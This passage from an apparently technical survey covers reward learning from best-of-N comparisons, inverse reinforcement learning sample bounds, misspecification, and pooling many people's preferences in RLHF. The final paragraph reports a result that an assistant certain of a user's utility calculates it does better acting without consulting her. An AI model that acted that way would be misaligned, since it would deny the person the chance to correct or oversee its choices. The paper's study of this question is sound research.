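Developers also often use best-of-N sampling to build comparisons, pairing the best of several answers to a request with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) applies its theory to this practice, assuming that whoever picks the best answer never makes a mistake. We use K instead of N for the number of answers per request, to avoid confusion with the number of observations.

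The mathematics is simplest when the rejected answer is a fresh random draw instead of one of the K. If no single answer is very likely and there are no ties, the learned score is then approximately

(K − 1) × ln(percentile) + a constant,

where the percentile is the share of the language model's answers that are no better than this one. The scores rank all answers correctly, but the gaps between them depend only on percentiles. With K = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile scores 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1, more than one at the 45th, whether people find it slightly better or vastly better. With K = 16 the gap is 10.4. A developer who needs to know how much better one answer is than another can't get that from these scores.

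In practice, the rejected answer comes from the same K answers, chosen either at random or because it is the worst. The better answer then always wins, so there are no mistakes from which to estimate the size of the gap. Maximum likelihood can always improve the fit by making the gaps larger, so the gaps grow without limit unless the scores are bounded. With such a bound, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler case as K increases.

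In the theory, margins grow in proportion to K, which makes pairs easier to rank. But connectivity falls, because the same few top answers win nearly every comparison and the data contain little information about the rest. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large K when labels are scarce and a small K when they are plentiful.

Their simulations support this. Large values of K worked best with little data, but K = 2 did at least as well with 8,192 or more pairs, and with 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10% higher than with K = 8. With real requests and answers, larger values also helped when data was scarce, but small values never did better than large ones.

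They also suggest changing which answers the language model produces. The margin between two answers grows when more of the model's other answers fall between them in quality, so a developer can widen the margins that matter most. To better separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, the developer would have the model generate more mediocre answers. In their test on safety data, adding lower-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

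Their case for a large K when labels are scarce depends on how much work it takes to pick the best answer. They estimate about log₂ K comparisons, or four for K = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons. In their experiment on real requests, 2,048 pairs with K = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with K = 2. If people had judged the answers two at a time, the first dataset would have taken 30,720 comparisons and the second 8,192. The second also required half as many generated answers. A large K saves labor only when people can pick out the best answer at a glance, as they might with images.

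## Learning from behavior over time, and what no amount of it reveals

Unlike a single purchase or pairwise comparison, much of what people do changes the options they will have next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from sequences of such actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early IRL algorithms in 2000.

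A state is a situation the person can be in, an action is something she can do there, and a policy is her rule for choosing what to do in each state. A reward function is a utility function for single steps. It assigns a number to each action in each state, and she wants the highest total over time.

### One behavior, many rewards

Suppose a woman is either at home or in a café, and every hour she either stays where she is or walks to the other place. When she is at home she walks to the café, and once there she stays. A reward counts 0.9 times as much for each hour she has to wait for it. Here are three reward functions that explain what she does:

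| What she does | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Walks to the café | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stays in the café | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walks home | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Under A she likes being in the café. Staying there for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so walking there from home is worth 9. Under B she doesn't care about being in the café, but she loves arriving and hates leaving. Under C she likes being at home half as much as being in the café, so staying at home for good is worth 5, less than the 9 she gets by walking to the café. Her behavior is the best possible under all three, and also if every reward is zero, because then all behavior is equally good.

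Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that produces every reward function that fits a given policy. With the woman's discount rate of 0.9, it becomes

reward = V(state) − 0.9 × V(next state) − penalty.

V can be any number for each state. The penalty is zero for an action she takes and can be any nonnegative number for an action she never takes. Reward A has V = 9 at home and 10 in the café, with penalties of 0.9 for staying at home and 1.9 for leaving the café. Reward B has the same penalties as A, but its V in the café is 0. Reward C has the same V as A, but its penalty for staying at home is only 0.4.

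Random mistakes would reveal the penalties. Suppose she chooses between two actions by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the best total reward each can lead to. At home, she would then walk to the café 71% of the time under A or B, but only 60% under C. With enough data, the learner can therefore rule out C, but A and B predict exactly the same behavior.

### Counting samples for the whole set

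Since behavior doesn't single out one reward function, Metelli and colleagues estimate all of those that fit, which they call the feasible set. They consider S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. The estimate succeeds if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε everywhere, and vice versa. They prove that this takes at least a constant times

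H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples, and that a simple method needs no more than this, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

We can see roughly where the factors come from. The learner must find out what each action does in each state at each step, for a total of SAH combinations. For each combination, it estimates the probabilities of S possible next states. An error in these probabilities can affect the rewards of all the remaining steps, so the estimates must be accurate to about ε/H, which takes H²/ε² samples. If the environment works the same way at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, which reduces H³ to H².

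The constants matter even more here than for linear utilities. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the lower bound is about 7 million samples, while the method's guarantee requires about 3 trillion.

Each of these samples is a query to a simulator, which returns what happens after an action, rather than an observed choice. The bounds assume that the learner already knows the person's policy. Learning a consistent person's policy takes far fewer samples. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier theory assumes a perfectly rational person, for whom seeing each state once is enough. In the example, that is 2,000 observations if her policy can change from step to step. Most of the data is therefore needed to learn how the world works.

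A learner that can't choose the states has to wait for them to come up. It watches trajectories, which are recorded runs of states and actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the wait with the same argument that worked for the coffee drinker's switching point. If the person visits M different states, and even the rarest appears in a fraction p of her trajectories, then

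N ≥ ln(M/δ)/p

trajectories include all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, a rarest state that appears in 1% of trajectories, and δ = 5%, that is 760.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, do not assume access to the simulator. If the learner has only recordings of the person's own behavior, it needs at most about H³S²/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, but this guarantee covers only the situations that her policy leads to. If the learner can explore the environment and ask what she would do, about H⁴S²A/ε² trajectories are enough to cover every policy. However, the theorem applies only when ε is below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is less than 10⁻²⁷ in the example, so it shows how the requirement grows but does not help in planning a study.

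Zhao and colleagues conclude that, with recorded data, IRL is "no harder than standard RL". They mean that the number of trajectories needed grows at about the same rate as when the reward is given and the learner only has to find a good policy, apart from a factor of at most about S. The comparison is fair, but standard RL produces a policy the learner can use, whereas IRL produces a set of rewards that includes the zero reward, and the learner still has to decide which one describes the person.

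### Checking one reward, or fitting one

Large state spaces make it impractical to learn the whole set of reward functions consistent with a person's behavior. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of observations of the person must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, S, even if a few known features describe both the rewards and how the environment works. They propose the less demanding task of estimating how far the person's behavior falls short of the best possible under a given reward function.

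In their example, a woman can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup. She always eats the muffin.

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true one | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Only Candidate 3 scores badly. Candidates 1 and 2 get the same score, even though Candidate 1 is nearly right and under Candidate 2 she loves soup and hates cake. She never eats either, so her behavior doesn't show which she likes better. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only other information, such as stated preferences, can help.

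For rewards that are linear in d features, their method needs about H³d log(1/δ)/ε² trajectories from the person and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² from exploring the environment. Neither number depends on how many states there are. With 10 features, 20 steps (H), a 5% chance of failure (δ) and a tolerance (ε) of 1 on a scale from −20 to 20, the first formula gives about 240,000 trajectories, which covers all linear rewards at once. To score a single reward function chosen in advance, the learner can average its total over the person's trajectories. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,950 trajectories are enough for that part of the calculation.

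The most recent result, from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is for learning one reward function instead of a set. It assumes that rewards are linear in d features and that the person acts somewhat randomly, in a way the learner knows. The squared error in the learned feature weights shrinks in proportion to d/N, where N is the number of trajectories. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√N. If actions have predictable results and the model is right, no method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. In that case, by standard large-sample theory, the average KL divergence between the person's trajectories and the learned ones is about d/(2N). With 10 features and 500 trajectories, that is 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

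This is the same rate as for noisy pairwise comparisons, and the small number depends on similar conditions. The error measure counts errors in each direction in the space of weights according to how much they affect behavior. It ignores any difference between two sets of weights that lead to the same behavior, and the main theorem assumes that no such pairs exist.

| Result | What it estimates | What it counts | Number needed |
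|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | All rewards that fit | Simulator queries | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, recorded data | All rewards that fit, judged on the person's own policy | The person's trajectories | H³S²/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, exploration | All rewards that fit, judged on every policy | The learner's trajectories | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues | How well given linear rewards fit | The person's trajectories | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² |
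| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | One linear reward | The person's trajectories | d/ε² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and ε means something different in each row, so the formulas show how the requirements grow but not which method needs the least data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's test to machines, such as a radar that adjusts its signal as a drone maneuvers around it. The drone's maneuvers act as prices and the radar's responses as bundles. The method produces a set of utility functions but doesn't give the number of observations needed to narrow the set to a stated accuracy. The data can refute the assumption that the radar is maximizing a utility function, because Afriat's theorem doesn't allow a constant one. This is an advantage over IRL, where a reward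 of zero everywhere fits any behavior, so no behavior can refute the assumption of maximization unless the analyst restricts the rewards.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward. A kind of data is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. This criterion comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

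They show that noisily rational behavior, even in unlimited amounts, leaves two kinds of change undetected:

- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to every reward, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function of the state. Reward B is reward A plus this term, with Φ equal to 10 in the café and 0 at home.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for the different results of an action without changing their average. It can also give any reward at all to a result that can't happen.

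Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies as long as the environment stays the same, so an assistant that plans the woman's day with B will choose as well as one that uses A.

Redistribution can cause serious errors if the environment changes. Suppose the café becomes so popular that nine walks in ten end with her being turned away at the door and going home. She was never turned away in the original data, so a learned reward function could give that outcome any value, say 5. An assistant that maximized this reward would have her leave her seat in the café to be turned away again and again.

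A change of environment can also supply the missing evidence. With the café this crowded, a woman with reward C would stay at home, because that is worth 5 and the best plan that starts with a walk is worth 4.95. A woman with reward A would keep trying. Both figures assume that being turned away is worth nothing in itself. Watching the two women in the new conditions therefore tells them apart, even if neither ever makes a mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose which environments to observe, and proves that the learned reward then works across a whole family of environments. The learned reward improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments the family contains.

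Other kinds of data can separate A from B. Suppose we ask the woman to compare an hour in the café with an hour at home, ignoring what comes before or after. The café's reward is higher by 1 under A, and the two are equal under B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would pick the café 73% of the time if her reward is A and 50% if it is B. A few dozen such answers would be enough to tell A from B, while unlimited observation of her daily routine would not.

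### When the decision rule is unknown

All of these results assume the learner knows how the person turns her preferences into actions, whether she maximizes perfectly or errs according to a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the decision rule a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They also suppose the learner already knows the person's complete policy, so more observations could not help.

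A learner that knows everything the café visitor will ever do can still explain it in very different ways:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | Reward A |
| Chooses the worst plan | Reward A with all signs reversed |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Walks to the café and stays there, whatever the rewards | 0 everywhere |

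Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner (a rule that maps reward functions to policies) that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can also ignore the reward there and return whatever policy the person follows.

An assistant that has to act with this little knowledge can't rule out high regret by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. To see why, let D be the distance between the best and worst policies under the reward function that puts them furthest apart. The assistant's policy lies somewhere between them. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps best and worst, so the assistant's regrets under the original and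 reversed rewards add up to D, and at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that it fails here:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit can be used to compute the policy, by applying one to the other. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for any pair that fits.
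2. The last two explanations in the table take only a few extra lines of code once we have the policy. They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
3. A realistic account of a person has to include how biased she is in each kind of situation. People disagree about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds, so this information doesn't follow from the policy alone and makes the program longer.
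4. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The third step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and their evidence for it is informal. They point to differences between cultures in how people explain the same behavior, and to the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The other steps don't depend on it. Even if the realistic account were as short as the others, simplicity would give the learner no strong reason to prefer it.

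A more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language the operations they use, such as reversing a sign, are short. A prior that favors short programs might still give one sign an advantage of a few bits, but that advantage would come from a convention of the language, such as whether "find the highest" is shorter to write than "find the lowest", and not from any evidence about the woman.

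### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

The table of explanations shows that assumptions about rationality alone are not enough. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we rule out the planner that chooses the worst plan. We also rule out the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than chance. But the third explanation remains possible, since a woman whose only wish is to do what she does is perfectly rational. To exclude it, we have to restrict the reward function, for example by making it depend only on a few features of the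 places she visits.

Economists make both kinds of assumption when they study purchases. Maximization excludes the shopper who always buys what she likes least, and "more is better" excludes the indifferent one. The sample sizes for linear and Leontief utilities therefore still hold, but they depend on these assumptions, which the purchases can't establish. The assumptions are much safer for choices between coffee and tea than for choices about a person's career or medical care.

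Another reply is to learn the decision rule from data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this and more detailed models of behavior as the two main ways to reduce errors in the assumed rule. For example, researchers could pay people to win a game, so that the reward is known, and study how they plan. This helps only if people plan much the same way when they pursue their own aims, which is another assumption, though many people would find it reasonable.

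Looking inside the decision process may provide evidence that behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob, who is playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds two tens. Alice calls his bet, which is the right choice under either of two opposite motives. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favor her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

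We could settle this by reading her decision algorithm, because one version calculates from the cards and the other from Bob's behavior. But we would have to know that a variable with a name like "estimate from cards" really stands for that, and nobody has such labels for a human brain. Asking Alice is easier, and her answer is useful evidence if we assume that she is honest and knows her own motives. That assumption is often good enough in ordinary life, and it is hard to see how any method could do without something like it.

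### When the assumed rule is almost right

Most methods assume noisy rationality and rely on it being close enough. Random errors do little harm under this assumption because they average out, but systematic biases remain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A learner that treats each bid as the person's true value plus random noise would conclude that people with high numbers really like chocolate more. Collecting more bids would make it more confident in this mistake.

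Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much error a learner can tolerate in the decision rule it assumes. They call an assumed rule ε-robust to the real one if every reward function the learner might infer is within ε of the true reward function. They measure this distance on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for reward functions that rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed rule can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

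A wrong discount rate can have this effect. Suppose the café visitor has reward A, makes Bradley–Terry mistakes and discounts by 0.90 an hour, but the analyst assumes 0.89. The following reward function reproduces all her choice probabilities exactly under the analyst's assumption:

| What she does | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 21.1 |
| Walks to the café | 0 | 200 |
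| Stays in the café | 1 | 0 |
| Walks home | 0 | −179.9 |

An assistant that plans with this reward and the correct discount rate of 0.90 will have her leave the café and stay at home for good, which is the opposite of what she wants. Starting from home, staying there is worth 211, while walking to the café is worth at most 209. Potential shaping causes this error because it is harmless only at the discount rate used to calculate it. At any other rate, a small part of the added term remains in every hour's reward, and if Φ is large enough, that part outweighs her real preferences.

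This is a worst case, because the analyst could also have picked a reward function with small numbers that fit her behavior and caused no trouble. If the analyst had allowed only rewards between −1 and 1, every function that fit would still have sent her to the café. But her behavior fits the large numbers just as well as the small ones, so the analyst has to set the limit.

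## Pooling the choices of many people, or of one person with conflicting aims

Most of the results so far are about one person's choices, but developers usually train a reward model on many people's comparisons, combined as if one person had made them all. If those people want different things, the fitted utility can be highest for an option that is nobody's favorite, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't correct this error.

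### A compromise that nobody likes best

Suppose an AI assistant can answer a question in three ways, and its users form two groups of equal size with these utilities:

| Answer | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Everyone's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair without recording who made them. Across both groups, A beats B 50.8% of the time, A beats C 50.3% of the time, and B beats C 62.5% of the time. Fitting one utility function to these comparisons by maximum likelihood gives B a score of 0.16, A a score of 0.01 and C a score of −0.17. A system that maximizes this score will always give answer B, even though neither group likes B best and A has a higher average utility.

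The first group gains 6 from getting A instead of B, and the second group loses only 4. But both gaps are large enough that people almost always pick whichever of the two their group prefers, so the two groups' choices nearly cancel out. B gets its high score from the comparisons with C, because the first group nearly always picks B, and the second group, which likes C only slightly better, picks B 27% of the time. If nobody made mistakes, every pair would split evenly and the three answers would tie.

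### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores from such a fit rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. In the example, the Borda counts are 55.9% for B, 50.6% for A and 43.6% for C.

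The proof relies on the fact that, under the maximum-likelihood scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In one example, a company trains an assistant to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant therefore learns to leave the grants out, which helps most students slightly and harms a few badly.

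The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently across options. The example violates this condition because the groups disagree strongly about A and not at all about B.

No other way of fitting the comparisons can fix this in general. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and the first group's utility for A is 4.5 instead of 10. Everybody still makes the same choices, but A's average utility falls from 5 to 2.25, below B's. A method that uses only choices must give the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

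Borda counts also give people a reason to answer dishonestly. In the example, members of the first group pick C over B only 2% of the time. If they did so 25% of the time, B's Borda count would fall to 50.1% and their favorite, A, would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method learns a range of utilities for each option instead of a single score. One version gives each option a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a list of possible utilities. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the option. A developer can then score each option by the low end of its range, which penalizes options that some people may strongly dislike.

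They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which half the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The last column shows how often it agreed with people about which answer was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
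|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of utilities, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of utilities, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range helped only when the developer used its low end. The method can't recover average utility, because the impossibility argument applies to it too. The method also treats each option's range as independent of every other option's, although the same person judges both options in a pair.

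### Random utility models

Economists describe a varied population with a random utility model (RUM), a probability distribution over utility functions. For each choice, the model draws a utility function at random, and the chooser takes the available option with the highest utility. The utility functions can vary because people differ or because one person's tastes change. Learning a RUM means learning to predict how often people will choose each option from any set, without necessarily knowing what any one person wants.

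Pairwise comparisons are not enough for this, even with three options and no mistakes. Consider two populations:

| | Half of the people rank | The other half rank | Choices from any pair | Choices from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50–50 | B 50%, C 50% |

If each person compares only one pair of options, a developer can't tell which of the two populations gave the answers, even with unlimited comparisons. Yet if offered all three options, nobody in the first population would choose B, while half of the second would.

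Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates* that if we know exactly how often people choose each option from every set of up to about √n of n options, we can predict their choices from every larger set to within a small constant error. To keep the error to at most ε, we need sets of up to a constant times √(n ln(1/ε)) options. If the sets are much smaller than √n, two random utility models (RUMs) can match on all of them even though people almost always choose a certain option from the full list under one model and almost never do under the other. No number of pairwise comparisons can therefore rule this out when the list is long.

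The square root comes from a result about polynomials. An option wins from a large set if it beats every rival in it, and choices from small sets show how often it beats a few rivals at once. Predicting choices from the large set using the small ones is like approximating "all n of these statements are true" with a polynomial that multiplies only a few of the statements together at a time. Mathematicians already knew that this requires a degree of about √n.

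The theorem is impractical to apply. With 100 options and a constant of one, the developer would need choice frequencies for all of the about 19 trillion sets of up to ten options. Using only the sets of exactly ten would not be enough. Chierichetti and colleagues construct a population whose choices from any set of ten split evenly among the options, as they would if people chose at random, but whose favorites from the full list are always among the same ten options.

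To predict choices from just one large set, a developer needs far fewer small sets. Their number grows only as a power of n, but their sizes must range up to about n/log n options. These bounds apply when the developer assumes nothing about the distribution of utilities. If everybody had the same utilities and made Bradley–Terry mistakes, pairwise comparisons would be enough.

### The worst-case loss

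*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility people can lose from pooling their choices. It defines a method's distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. In the three-answer example, this ratio is 1.25.

Their analysis assumes that everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with utility gaps multiplied by β, the same number for everyone. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

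(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits one reward model and trains the system on its scores, has a distortion of at most the square of this number if nothing restricts how far training can change the system.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
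|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The more reliably people choose, the greater the possible loss, because reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. Suppose β is 10 and there are 100 options. For 43% of people, option A is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. For the other 57%, A is worth 0 and everything else is worth 0.2. Every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, so the developer can't identify A as the best option, even though its average utility is 0.43, which is 3.8 times the 0.11 average for each other option. This ratio approaches 5 as the 0.2 and the size of the first group shrink together.

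Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a random mix of options that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the three-answer example, it would always give A, because A narrowly beats both B and C. But A's majority over C is so small that the developer would need about 61,000 comparisons of the two for a 95% chance of seeing A ahead.

RLHF does much worse when a KL constraint keeps the system close to its original behavior. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or without bound if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. As with cyclic preferences, maximum likelihood fits rarely compared pairs badly, and the constraint may leave the system choosing mainly between the options in such a pair. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee in these cases too.

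### Several answers from the same person

A developer can recover average utility by asking each person the same question several times. One answer per person gives only how often people choose a given option on average. Repeated answers also show how that probability varies from person to person, and so how strongly each person feels.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison to rank AI models by average utility, when the smallest difference in average utility between two models is Δ. The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap, cuts off impossible values and averages the results. The cutoff creates a bias that shrinks slowly as repeats increase, so this method needs at least about 1/Δ² repeats. Better methods need only about log(1/Δ), and no method can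 improve on that growth rate.

In one of the better methods, a person who picks A in W of T answers gets an estimated gap of

(H_W − H_(T−W))/β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

The average of this estimate matches the first T terms of an infinite series for the true gap, and the bias from the missing terms shrinks exponentially as T grows. Ten repeats bring the bias below 0.01 when β is 1, but it takes about 300 when β is 5, because large gaps are harder to measure. Another method in the same paper varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

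Existing data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, or fewer than three per user. As with majority voting, the theory assumes that repeated answers are independent.

### A utility function for each person

Learning each person's utility function separately would avoid pooling, but few people make enough comparisons. A reward model may describe each answer with thousands of features. With 4,096 features, and ε and δ both at 5%, the formula for error-free comparisons gives about 82,000 comparisons per person, leaving out the constant.

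Low-rank methods assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a few shared utility functions. The learner estimates these functions from everyone's data, then has to find only a few weights for each new person. With eight shared functions, the same formula gives 220 comparisons.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether this works on real people. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, their model predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from. But removing the personal part changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM, a dataset with roughly a tenth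 as much data per person.

The personal part didn't help new users either. With five comparisons each, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points because it fitted noise, and with 10, 25 or 50 comparisons it never beat the shared part alone. LoRe, an earlier low-rank method from 2025, did worse than the original reward model in their tests. They report that a bug in LoRe's released code affected the higher accuracies published for it.

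The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per person. They caution that real preferences may be weaker, or take a form their model can't represent. Alternatively, the people in these datasets may agree more than developers expect, at least about the answers they saw.

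A different kind of model seems to need very little personal data. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports the following accuracies on comparisons from Chatbot Arena:

| Earlier comparisons per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Accuracy stopped improving after three comparisons. These figures only compare different amounts of personal data, so they don't show how much more accurate the model is than one that treats everyone alike.

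Other information can replace some of the comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) presents a method that uses a text profile of the user, such as past reviews, instead of comparisons. It performed about as well as the best low-rank method it was tested against, though a method that learns from examples of each user's preferences did slightly better. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a few comparisons per user with a shared pool of unlabeled answers. The model predicts each user's preferences for these answers, then trains on its own predictions.

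### A policy for each group

Developers who can't learn about each person may still know which groups a person belongs to. In the three-answer example, giving A to the first group and C to the second would raise average utility from 5, with the best single answer, to 7.5.

Groups often overlap, since one user can be both a parent and a coffee expert. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the lowest possible distortion for every group at once, using one comparison per person. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, but grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite option that the system is allowed to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

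The guarantee takes a lot of data. With four options and six groups, the smallest containing 10% of people, their formula requires about 1.9 million comparisons to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no fixed mix of options beats the system's choices by more than 10 percentage points in any group. (This is for a KL limit of 0.5, when the system chooses which pairs to show.)

The method worked with far fewer comparisons in an experiment based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the distortion for the worst-off of six groups. It averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody. The worst-off group therefore did worse under ordinary Nash learning than under random choice.

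### One person with several aims

A person who cares about both accuracy and warmth may be unable to say which of two answers is better when one is more accurate and the other is warmer. Most datasets require her to choose anyway. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that forcing this choice makes a rational person look careless.

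They suppose she settles each forced choice by weighing her aims, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. Say her weight on accuracy averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one answer is more accurate than another by 0.5 and less warm by 0.4, she picks it whenever her weight on accuracy is above 0.44, which is about 71% of the time. If an answer is better by 0.05 on both, she always picks it. The average utility gap is 0.05 in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model with a single noise level can't match both choice frequencies, and it would treat the effect of her conflicting aims as error.

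This also affects whether an AI assistant consults her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that is certain of her utility function, and models her as making random mistakes, calculates that it does better by acting without consulting her.

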